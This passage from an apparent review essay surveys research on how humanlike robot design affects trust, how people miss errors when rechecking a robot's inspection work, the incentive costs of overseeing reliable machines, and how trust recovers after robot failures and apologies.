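A likely reason is that a picture shows little except the robot's appearance, so a face strongly influences people's answers. Beside a real robot, people also notice how fast it moves, how much noise it makes and whether it drops things. Pictures understate a face's effect on behaviour, because a robot in a picture can't hand anybody a tool or turn its eyes towards a box. A manufacturer that tests a cobot's face by showing workers a picture may therefore expect too much goodwill and miss the face's effect on how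 they work.

*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* pooled 30 studies with 1,944 participants and found no significant difference in acceptance between robots in the same room and robots on a screen or in virtual reality. The overall effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.16, and trust did not differ significantly either. Humanlike features can still have different effects in person and in pictures, because this meta-analysis compared physical robots with virtual ones regardless of how they looked. Suppose people who meet two robots in person rate both the plain one and the humanlike one at 60, while people who see pictures rate them at 55 and 65. The average is 60 in both groups, but only the people who saw pictures rated the humanlike robot higher.

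### The same two designs in a factory and in care

Differences between fields are hard to interpret when each field studies its own robots and tasks. In *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020) partly addressed this problem with an online survey of 228 people in Germany. Each person read about robots in either production or care, and saw a picture of a humanlike robot and one of a functional, technical-looking robot in that setting. All the pictures had the same style, perspective and colours.

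The combination of setting and design had a significant effect on trust (p = .019), but neither did by itself. People trusted the functional robot in production more than the humanlike robot in production or the robots in care. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in trust.

Participants also rated each robot on 22 pairs of opposites, such as "usable" and "inoperable". In the table, 0 is the most positive rating and 5 the most negative.

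| | Production, humanlike | Production, functional | Care, humanlike | Care, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| Predictable | 1.93 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Reliable | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Warm-hearted | 3.12 | 3.49 | 2.02 | 3.48 |
| Average of all 22 pairs | 1.99 | 2.08 | 1.82 | 2.21 |

The functional robot got higher usability ratings in production, while the humanlike one got higher ratings in care by about the same margin. Reliability ratings also reversed between the two settings, though the gaps were small and Biermann and colleagues tested only the overall average for significance.

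In production, people gave the humanlike robot a slightly better average rating even though they trusted it less. They found it warmer and prettier, but they found the other robot more usable and predictable. An employer who asks staff which cobot they prefer could therefore buy the one staff trust less.

The humanlike design also affected warmth much less in production (0.37 points) than in care (1.46). People may hardly see a robot's human features as human when they picture it on an assembly line, which would fit the finding that Sawyer's eyes did not make the robot seem more humanlike.

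Only 14 of the 228 participants worked in production at the time, and none met either robot in person. Pictures tend to exaggerate effects on opinion, so the difference in trust could be even smaller with a real robot.

### Why a factory might be different

According to TU Berlin's summary, Roesler argues that human features can hide the fact that a robot is a tool and so reduce trust. The usability ratings support this, because the same kind of design was rated higher or lower depending on the job. The experiments with names fit this explanation less well. Factory workers who read about a cooperative cobot trusted it more when it was called Paul than when it had a model number, although a human name should disguise a tool at least as well as eyes do.

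People may also want different things from the two kinds of robot. Someone who trusts a companion robot may mainly feel comfortable with it, while an operator who trusts a cobot expects it to get the parts right. *Calm beats cute*, a 2026 study of breathing-companion robots, found that people who rated a robot as more humanlike also rated it as more trustworthy (a coefficient of 0.58), but the link with perceived competence was much weaker (0.14). These correlations don't show that humanlike features caused the trust, but they suggest that a robot can gain trust as a companion without seeming much better at its job. That kind of trust is of little use to an operator who needs to know whether a brick is the right colour.

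False expectations could also explain the difference. EU-OSHA and *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) both discuss them. A social robot talks and responds to the person in front of it, so it can often meet some of the expectations its features raise, but a cobot with eyes on a display may not be able to see.

The cobot experiments gave mixed support to the disappointment explanation. In Onnasch and Hildebrandt's experiment, trusting behaviour fell more steeply after a failure with the humanlike robot, but Roesler and Onnasch saw no sign that the reliability gap in theirs widened. People in the survey also trusted the functional robot more in production without having seen either robot fail, so disappointment cannot explain all of the difference between the fields, though it may add to it.

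Distraction explains the performance results better than the trust results. A child who looks at a tutoring robot's face is paying attention to the lesson, but an operator who looks at a cobot's face is looking away from the part, so the same habit hurts performance more in a factory. Distraction cannot explain why survey respondents trusted the humanlike production robot less, because they had no task to be distracted from.

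Finally, industrial experiments may be too few and too small to show a benefit. An experiment with 44 people would detect a medium effect just over one time in three. Detecting it four times in five takes about 128 people. Testing whether a face has a different effect in two fields would take about 512 people, if the difference between the fields were also medium-sized and each person saw only one robot. Biermann and colleagues could use fewer people because everybody rated both designs. Small samples could hide a benefit, but they don't explain well why two experiments with Sawyer both found that people perceived it as less reliable when it had a face.

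Whether a human feature suits the task may matter more than whether the robot is social or industrial. In the 2021 meta-analysis, human features helped most when they made sense for the task, for example when a robot's eye movements showed what it was working on. Faces and voices often suit social robots, because looking at people and talking to them is a large part of the job. On a cobot they are more often decorative. But Sawyer's eyes helped people predict its movements in an industrial task when they showed where its arm would go and someone had explained them. Fit with the task explains more of the evidence than the idea that factory workers dislike faces, and designers can check for that fit before adding a face.

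### Larger and newer studies

*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), a meta-analysis of 62 studies with 18,878 participants, found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust in robots and software agents. The correlation was weaker for physical robots than for agents without a body, in organisations than outside them, for collaborators than for servants, and for machines people met on site than for those they dealt with remotely.

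A cobot on a factory floor meets all four conditions. But the same studies often meet several of them at once, so the conditions are not independent evidence. The result for remote studies agrees with the finding that pictures exaggerate people's opinions.

An AI agent that exists only as software has no body, so a persona might affect trust more than a cobot's face does. But the agent works in an organisation, where appearance and personality had weaker effects, although voice had a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues measured how much people trusted the agents, so their results do not show whether the agents deserved it.

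Research on customer service gives more favourable results. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, a meta-analysis of 108 samples with 11,053 people, found that anthropomorphism had a positive effect on trust, according to *Talking body*. The meta-analysis distinguishes the human qualities that customers see in a robot from the robot's design, which is only one of several possible causes. Customers who already like and trust a robot may also be more likely to see human qualities in it. The result is therefore weaker evidence for adding a face than it would be if researchers had varied only the face.

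Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found the opposite effect. They pooled 287 effect sizes from experiments in which people judged an AI system against a human doing the same job. People generally preferred the human slightly, and this preference was stronger when the AI looked human or used humanlike language (−0.376, p = .009). But only 18 of the 287 effect sizes involved humanlike AI, and the effect was smaller and not significant (−0.150, p = .27) before the researchers controlled for other features of the AI, the task and the users.

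Li and colleagues found that human features affected acceptance mainly among consumers. Most of the features they examined made little difference in professional settings, such as courts and hospitals. They had expected the two settings to differ, partly because professionals have to justify their decisions to others. For example, a maintenance engineer who has to explain why a machine was restarted would struggle to justify it by the assistant's friendly manner.

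*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, found similarly mixed results in five studies of humanlike AI. Several experiments found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, warmth raised trust in humanlike chatbots more than competence did, while competence mattered more for machinelike ones. The newer work supports the 2021 finding that the benefit depends on the setting, but does not establish why.

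### Students for an hour and operators for months

Most participants in the cobot experiments that used a real robot were students or recent graduates who spent less than an hour with it. Short sessions are common throughout the field. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a longer study of a robot barista's users, explains that long studies in natural settings are hard to design and take a lot of work. The evidence that human features help social robots therefore also comes mostly from first encounters, and some of the advantage may fade.

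In *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust*, people worked with either a physical robot or a virtual agent in ten sessions over six weeks, and trust did not differ between the two. A longer experiment comparing a cobot with and without a face could follow the same schedule.

Interviews in factories give some idea of how workers respond to a humanlike robot after the first weeks. For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (2015), Sauppé and Mutlu visited three American manufacturers that had owned a Baxter, a robot with eyes on its screen, for four to eight months. One used it to put stacks of medical cups into a bagging machine. Workers related to the robot as a social being and relied on its cues to understand what it was doing, which was important for feeling safe near it.

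This suggests that people can keep responding socially to a robot for months, even in a factory. But only three of the 17 people interviewed were operators, and the rest were managers or maintenance staff. No site had a Baxter without eyes for comparison, and workers who feel safe near an arm are not necessarily safer.

*Deploying Robots in a Production Environment* reports interviews with ten workers at a semiconductor factory and separates their expectations before the robots arrived from their experience of getting used to them. The cobot experiments cover little more than the start of that adjustment.

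Students also lack some of the pressures of the job. The operators Sauppé and Mutlu describe each had to meet a quota at their workstation. An operator who is behind may skip a check without trusting the robot any more than before. So a face that has no effect on a student's checking might still lead an operator to skip checks, if it takes up time or attention the operator can't spare.

Errors are also much rarer in real work than in experiments. Researchers have to plant mistakes close together because a cobot that fails once in 1,000 boxes would make no mistakes in more than 98% of sixteen-box sessions. An operator who handles 400 boxes a shift would see such a mistake about once every two and a half shifts. None of the cobot experiments tested whether a face makes any difference after hundreds of boxes without a mistake, when the operator has had the most encouragement to stop checking.

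## Do people catch fewer errors when a machine shares the inspection?

When missing a fault would be serious, employers often have a second inspector repeat the first one's check, which safety researchers call sequential redundancy. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates the expected benefit. If one inspector finds 70% of faults and an equally good second inspector finds 70% of the remaining 30%, together they find 91%. A third would bring the total to 97.3%. A cobot with a camera can do the first inspection, leaving the operator to catch whatever it missed.

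A second inspection adds its full benefit only if the second inspector searches as carefully as somebody working alone. People in groups often try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. For example, they clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others are doing it with them. Social loafing is strongest when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. An operator who rechecks parts after a reliable machine usually meets all three conditions.

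Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system caught 25% fewer failures than people who did it alone. Even together, they caught no more than one person working alone. The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance.

### Ninety minutes of circuit boards

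*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and the students sharpened one small patch at a time by moving the mouse over it. This let the researchers record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took. The task lasted about 90 minutes, and the students got no feedback.

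Everyone first watched Panda, the kind of robot arm that Roesler had called Paul, hold a webcam over trays of boards. One group then worked alone while Panda supposedly inspected other boards. The researchers told the other group that Panda had already checked their boards, and asked them to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had placed red marks on the images to show the defects Panda had supposedly found. Every defect in the first 240 images had a mark, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 images did not.

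People working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30, so the second group missed more than twice as many (1.70 versus 0.77). The published p-value is .029, but it appears to come from a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .06. The researchers had registered their prediction in advance, which makes the one-tailed test easier to defend, but the result is based on five defects per person and needs repeating with more people.

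The loss did not show in any measure of effort. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and sped up from around 19 seconds per image to around 11. Both said they had tried hard, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task. A supervisor who timed or questioned them would have concluded that the double check was working.

The robot still improved the inspection overall. People working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects, so they missed about 19. The table compares this with the number that the robot and its partners missed together, assuming that the partners left its correct marks in place.

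| | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 19 |
| Robot alone | 5 |
| Robot, then the double check people actually made | 1.7 |
| Robot, then a double check as good as solo inspection | 0.8 |

These figures depend on the success rate the researchers gave the robot, and a real vision system might do much worse. But they show that a loss of attention is not a reason to remove the machine. The danger is that a manager will use people's accuracy when inspecting alone to predict how many defects get through. In this experiment, that prediction would have been less than half the true number.

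### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues think that people kept uncovering the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2012) in which people opened the information that would have exposed an automated aid's mistake, missed the mistake, and did not know afterwards what the information had been. Experienced operators do this too. Sarter and colleagues (2007) found that most pilots scanned the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

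*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, helps show where the failure occurs. A sign of trouble has to be available, and the person has to detect it and then interpret it correctly. Mouse tracking confirms only that a defect was on screen. A log showing that inspectors opened each image is therefore little evidence that they inspected it.

Cymek and colleagues inferred the drop in attention from the missed defects and did not measure it. They suggest recording brain activity in future studies. A cheaper test would be to blank the screen occasionally and ask people what they had just uncovered.

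### Was it loafing?

The two groups also had different tasks, which could explain the result without any loafing. People working alone had 96 unmarked defects to find, while those working after the robot had none in the first 240 images and then five. Rare defects are easier to miss even without a machine, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. By the last block, people working alone had found nearly 60 defects themselves, while those working after the robot may have found none. They might have missed just as many if software had marked the defects instead of a robot.

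The marks could also have drawn people's eyes away from the rest of the board. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024) raises a related concern about AI systems that highlight the parts of an image their decisions are based on.

Cymek ran a similar procedure with a supposed human partner. Participants searched for the letter E in images resembling mammograms. Second inspectors saw a partner's correct marks for three blocks, but in the fourth the marks stopped, leaving nine letters for them to find. They found 3.05 on average, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, not a significant difference. This doesn't show that people loaf more with robots than with other people, because the letters were much harder to find than the circuit-board defects and each group had only 19 people. Those working alone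 also had few targets, nine in every 80 images instead of 24, so their job was more like the second inspectors' job.

People seem more likely to loaf when they have other work to do. In an earlier study by Cymek and Manzey (2022), people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more faults. An operator who assembles one board while checking the next is closer to this situation than a student who only has to search.

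Hiding the first inspector's results may help. Neither Cymek and Manzey's study nor Cymek's later one found any loafing when the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. In the letter task, pairs who worked this way found 6.38 of nine letters per block, compared with 3.58 for one person. A factory could do the same by hiding the machine's marks until the operator has finished searching, but it would lose any time the marks save.

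People don't always feel less responsible when they share work with a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people whose team had committed a moral failure held themselves more responsible when their partner was an AI system (47.8) than when it was a person (40.8). But the circuit-board inspectors also felt responsible and still missed defects.

### Would a face or a name make it worse?

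The circuit-board experiment cannot show that a face or a name makes people miss defects. It varied whether people had a robot partner, not how humanlike the partner was, and everyone who had a partner worked with Panda, a bare arm.

The theory of social loafing does not settle the matter either. A humanlike robot might feel more like a teammate, which should encourage loafing. But people also loaf less when they feel that somebody is judging their work, and a robot with eyes might make them feel that way. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) expected people to loaf more with a robot than with a human partner because they would feel less judged. Participants filled gift bags with coloured cotton balls. They filled about as many with either partner as they did alone, although they tended to report the least effort with the robot.

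*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports the closest test. Ninety-three students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from a system named SAM, whose advice was wrong half the time. SAM appeared as either a humanoid robot or a camera lens. Its voice either stayed monotone, rose and fell at random, or rose as if asking a question on the wrong part of its advice.

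The researchers scored how well people told good advice from bad, with zero meaning that they could not tell the difference. The average was 3.06 with the humanoid and 2.87 with the lens, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. SAM seemed more humanlike with the random voice than with the monotone, but the scores were almost the same (2.16 and 2.06). The informative voice raised the score to 4.54, as expected, since its pitch signalled every error and the researchers had taught people to listen for it. The random voice is more relevant to cobots, because it made the machine seem more humanlike without making people worse at catching its errors.

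Two things limit how far this applies to a factory. People did not rate the humanoid as more humanlike than the lens, so the comparison of appearances was weak. SAM was also often wrong, and people learned the right answer after every ship, so they had little reason to stop checking. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* also studied whether people notice a robot's errors, but it compared speech with a screen on the same humanoid robot. No published experiment appears to have tested humanlike design in a shared inspection where the machine rarely misses errors.

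Such an experiment could reuse the circuit boards. Three groups would see identical marks that missed the same five defects. One group would hear that the marks came from inspection software, another from a plain robot arm, and the third from the same arm with a face and a name. A fourth group would work without marks or a partner, on boards with only five defects. If this group missed as many defects as the others, the rarity of defects would explain the loss. The difference between the two robot groups would show the effect of the face and name. If that effect were half as large as the loss that Cymek and colleagues found, the researchers would need about 120 people in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting it.

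### When errors are rare

Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always finds an error if there is one. If a machine gets one part in 20 wrong, an operator finds an error for every 200 seconds of checking on average. If it improves to one in 1,000, finding each error takes nearly three hours. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews older experiments that suggest the rarity of errors affects how well people detect them. People detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

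According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Missed errors therefore don't mean that people trust reliable machines too much. An operator can recheck a good machine more often than necessary and still overlook its one mistake, as the circuit-board inspectors did when they searched nearly every part of every board.

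In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects, faults that gave no outward sign. Participants often expressed high confidence after missing one. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if caution fades this quickly, monthly machine failures will do little to keep an operator careful.

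Other recent experiments found both benefits and drawbacks to AI help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in video games, a job much like inspecting parts on a screen. AI help greatly improved their detection of subtle defects, but their accuracy fell when the AI described an image wrongly or misjudged whether it had a defect. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that AI advice improved performance and reduced workload in a simulated control room, but that operators could become less aware of the state of the process as they came to depend on the advice. Operators need that awareness most when the advice is wrong and they have to work out the fault themselves.

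Experiments on industrial AI do not always count the errors people miss. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a dashboard with a conversational AI system and measured how willing people said they were to rely on each, but not whether they accepted wrong advice.

### Paying people to check a reliable machine

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School treat checking as work that people must be paid enough to do. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to oversee an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable.

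For a worker whose time is worth $18 an hour, a ten-second check costs five cents. If the employer cannot see whether the worker checks, it can pay a bonus for every part that turns out to be correct. If the machine is wrong once in 20 parts, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by five percentage points, so a bonus of $1 just covers the effort. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 parts, the bonus has to be $50. The employer also has to pay it on almost every part, because nearly all of them are correct whether or not anybody checks.

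Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the machine is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The finished work is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). Effort affects this probability only through the product of *p* and *q*(*e*), which shrinks towards zero as the machine improves. With a simple bonus for correct work, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, even if the employer pays the bonus only on parts picked for a random spot check. Under more elaborate schemes, such as bonuses for reaching a target, pay still has to grow without limit as the machine's errors become rarer, as long as it depends only on whether the finished work is correct.

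An employer who can verify each correction could instead pay $50 for every real error caught, which averages five cents a part if one part in 1,000 has an error. But as the machine improves, workers would wait longer for a bonus and might stop expecting one. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. If one part in 100 has a planted fault and catching it earns $5, each check is worth an average of five cents, however rare real errors are.

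Airports already plant fake threats in X-ray images of baggage to make targets less rare. In a factory, planted faults would also show how many faults each operator misses, which search time does not show. But operators must not be able to tell planted faults from real ones, and someone has to make sure that no part with a planted fault leaves the line.

Paying people more may do more to extend their searches than to improve their attention. The model assumes that workers weigh effort against pay, but the circuit-board inspectors were students earning course credit, and they still searched nearly all of every board. They had trouble noticing the defects. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people and AI performed better together when bonuses varied with how much human judgement was likely to add. The bonuses also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks, which would be a serious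 drawback on a production line.

Employers could also ask people to check less. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know what to check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI prediction was confident. The best policy in their analysis was to let the AI decide the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people.

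This saves attention for the cases that need it, but nobody checks for the machine's confident errors. If Panda had been confident about the boards where it missed a defect, this policy would have let all five defects through, compared with 1.7 for the inattentive double check.

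## Is a humanlike machine forgiven more easily after it fails?

An operator who notices a machine's mistake has to decide how much to trust it afterward, and researchers disagree about how humanlike features affect that decision.

Some expect people to forgive a humanlike machine more easily because everyone knows that humans make mistakes. Many people assume that a machine will do the same job correctly every time, so one error from a plain computer may suggest that it is broken, while the same error from something humanlike seems ordinary. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites evidence from customer service that human features made a chatbot seem more honest and made customers more willing to forgive poor service.

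Others expect people to be more disappointed when a humanlike machine fails, because looking or talking like a person makes it seem to have a person's abilities. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* predicts that any extra trust a machine gains from its looks will fade quickly once people see its mistakes.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

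According to the easy-error hypothesis, people also lose more trust in a machine when it fails at something they find easy. In an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues (2006), people searched for targets with an automated aid that missed targets only on the easy trials or only on the difficult ones. People whose aid had missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where it missed nothing and they most needed its help, and their overall performance suffered.

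Their reasoning would have been sound if the aid had been a person. A colleague who can't tell a pink brick from a grey one is unlikely to spot a hairline crack. But a camera may confuse pink with grey under a coloured lamp and still find cracks that no person could see. If human features encourage people to judge a machine as they would a colleague, those features should make this error more common. Roesler and Onnasch saw no sign of this with their pink and grey bricks, but their groups were very small.

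### Advice that kept getting worse

The best-known evidence that people forgive humanlike machines comes from *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). In its three experiments, a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. People's trust held up better when the agent was more humanlike, and the effect was larger when people were more uncertain. De Visser and colleagues call this resistance to breakdowns in trust "trust resilience". The differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents also tried to repair trust as a person would, so what a machine does after an error may matter more than what it looks like.

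Whether resilience is good depends on whether the fault lasts. Suppose a cobot hands over the wrong brick. A passing reflection may have interfered with its camera, and it will get only one of the next 200 boxes wrong. Or the camera may have slipped, and it will get one box in ten wrong until somebody fixes it. The operator can carry on as before or check the next 100 boxes. As in the earlier examples, a check takes ten seconds and a missed fault takes ten minutes to rework.

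| Checking the next 100 boxes | It was a reflection | The camera has slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |
| Rework avoided, on average | 300 s | 6,000 s |
| Result | 700 s lost | 5,000 s saved |

Forgiving the cobot saves about 12 minutes if the cause was a reflection but loses about 83 minutes if the camera has slipped, so the operator should forgive it only if the chance of a slipped camera is below about 12%. That threshold should be much lower if a missed fault could injure somebody. An operator whose trust doesn't change is sensibly resilient if the cause was a reflection, but overtrusting if the camera has slipped.

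It is often hard to know which case applies. *Helping or watching it happen* notes that people usually have to infer the cause of a robot's failure from what they can see it do. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants also judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had enough evidence.

In *Almost Human* the advice kept getting worse, so people who kept trusting the agent probably trusted it too much by the end. Earlier, their trust may have been better justified than the distrust of people who worked with the plain computer, if those people gave up on it while most of its advice was still good.

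A replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, casts doubt on whether the effect exists. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words on their own, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the reliability of each fell in steps from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and 0%. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them.

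The replication has weaknesses too. If the researchers divided the words evenly, each agent had only six words at each level of reliability. Every participant also saw all four agents fail, and may have learned to distrust them all. Still, a humanlike design is unlikely to protect trust if people don't notice it. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley found in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* that simple cues neither made an automated agent seem human nor improved trust in it.

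### Why a cobot's face had the opposite effect

After the Sawyer cobot failed, trusting behaviour fell further if the robot had a face than if it didn't. This appears to conflict with the finding that trust in humanlike machines is more resilient, but the experiments were different enough that both results could be right.

One difference is how suddenly the machine failed. When advice goes from always right to right two times in three, people need to see several errors before they can be sure it has changed. Until then, those who are unsure of the answer themselves can go on believing that the adviser is competent. A wrong brick after a run of perfect boxes is much harder to explain away. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people who supervised a system with the help of an automated aid, and found that the aid's failures affected trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations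 did, so a single clear failure can undo a good deal of earlier success.

The other difference is that the avatar gives advice, while the cobot acts. A user can ignore a doubtful answer on a screen, but an operator holding the wrong brick has to do something about it. An avatar's appearance also suits giving advice better than decorative eyes suit a cobot's work.

These explanations are guesses, because no experiment has separated the two differences. To separate them, researchers could compare a screen adviser with a robot arm, make each fail suddenly for some people and gradually for others, and give half of each group a version with human features. If the pace of failure matters rather than the type of machine, a face should protect trust in an arm whose accuracy slowly declines. That would be dangerous in a factory, where grippers wear out and lenses get dirty gradually.

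### A charming robot that became rude

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 50 men talked in person with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden person operated from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with one group, and said the same words while staying still with the other. Participants chose survival items for a desert island and ranked five paintings, and the researchers counted how often they changed a choice to match the robot's suggestion. After two sessions without errors, Pepper suddenly began to interrupt, wander off the subject and defend its suggestions with illogical reasons.

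Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that the errors cut the robot's influence by more than half. It is less clear how much more they hurt the expressive version. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. The researchers, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), write more cautiously in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors.

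When the expressive robot erred, two brain regions that help people judge intentions and notice broken rules became more active and worked together more closely. Participants with more oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted the robot less during those errors and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that people treated the errors as bad behaviour rather than as malfunctions. These findings are stronger evidence about how people interpret a mistake than about whether they punish a humanlike machine more heavily for it.

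The errors also differed from a cobot's, since interrupting someone is rude and handing over the wrong brick is not. Five paintings have no correct ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether the drop in trust was deserved. The failures came in the last session, when participants may have been tired, although further analyses that varied the order gave a little support to the same pattern. Ewart de Visser, who worked on both this experiment and *Almost Human*, told George Mason University that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized".

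### People who followed a robot that had just failed

Sometimes a failure barely reduces reliance. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), 26 people followed a robot to a conference room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes it leading people into the wrong room and driving in circles. While the participants read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participants came out, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

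The researchers then tried worse failures on a few more people. The experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, and others saw it point towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most people shown the dark room still did not leave the way they had come in. However, Georgia Tech reports that obvious errors during the emergency did make people question the robot. Robinette told R&D World that only three of all 42 participants left by the marked exit.

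This robot, a brightly lit machine with white arms for pointing and "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, was not especially humanlike. The researchers suspect that people under time pressure took it for an authority. If so, the label may have mattered more than the robot's shape.

Following the robot may also have been more reasonable than it appears. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting could still have the right evacuation route stored, so trusting it for one task and not the other would show good specificity, in Lee and See's sense. Some participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in a real fire. Only about 13 people had seen the robot perform badly before the alarm. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would include no refusers about 5% of the time.

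Findings from later and related work are mixed. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech. Those simulations may not predict behaviour in a smoky hallway, and *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* notes that no earlier study had checked whether people respond to a guide robot in virtual reality as they do in a real building. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which the robot's directions differed from the crowd's route. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself, but following it helps them only if its directions are right.

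Having a machine admit in general terms that it can be wrong doesn't help much either. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, robots introduced themselves as fallible and gave random advice on simulated life-or-death decisions. Participants still often changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Humanlike social behaviour raised their trust modestly, and a humanlike body added little.

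### What an apology restores

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested apologies with 30 students and a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a store in the other. In each task, it succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed once, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. Average trust was 65.3 out of 100 before the first task.

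| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Lost trust recovered | 44% | 38% |

Every participant received the apology, so some of this trust might have returned without it, for instance as people's annoyance wore off.

The apology mainly made people like the robot again. In the fetching task, ratings of its warmth and communication rose to the high 70s, above where they had started. Ratings of its competence fell to the low 50s after the failure and recovered only to the low 60s. An apology is some evidence of good manners, so the recovery in warmth makes sense. The smaller recovery in competence is harder to justify, because apologizing did not make the next delivery more likely to succeed. Participants rated how much of the time the robot would be reliable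 or meet the needs of the task, and it had made one good delivery out of two, which is too few to settle on any figure.

After one failure, 90% of participants were willing to give the robot a similar task, and after two, 63% were. Some of those who were no longer willing said that two errors in two simple tasks showed the robot was not reliable enough for construction work. Some who were still willing said the apology justified one more try, which should worry a safety manager. The five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted it even less after its first apology, and several said they would prefer immediate action on a noisy site. Five people are too few to show more than that an apology may backfire with some people.

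### Where people look when a robot fails

People can also learn from an apology that something went wrong. In *Gazing at Failure* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2025), 27 people wore eye-tracking glasses while they worked with a one-armed mobile robot to solve four tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fit together to fill a shape. Once in each puzzle, the robot either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece or put a piece in the wrong place and then corrected itself. It apologised each time to 13 participants and said nothing to the other 14.

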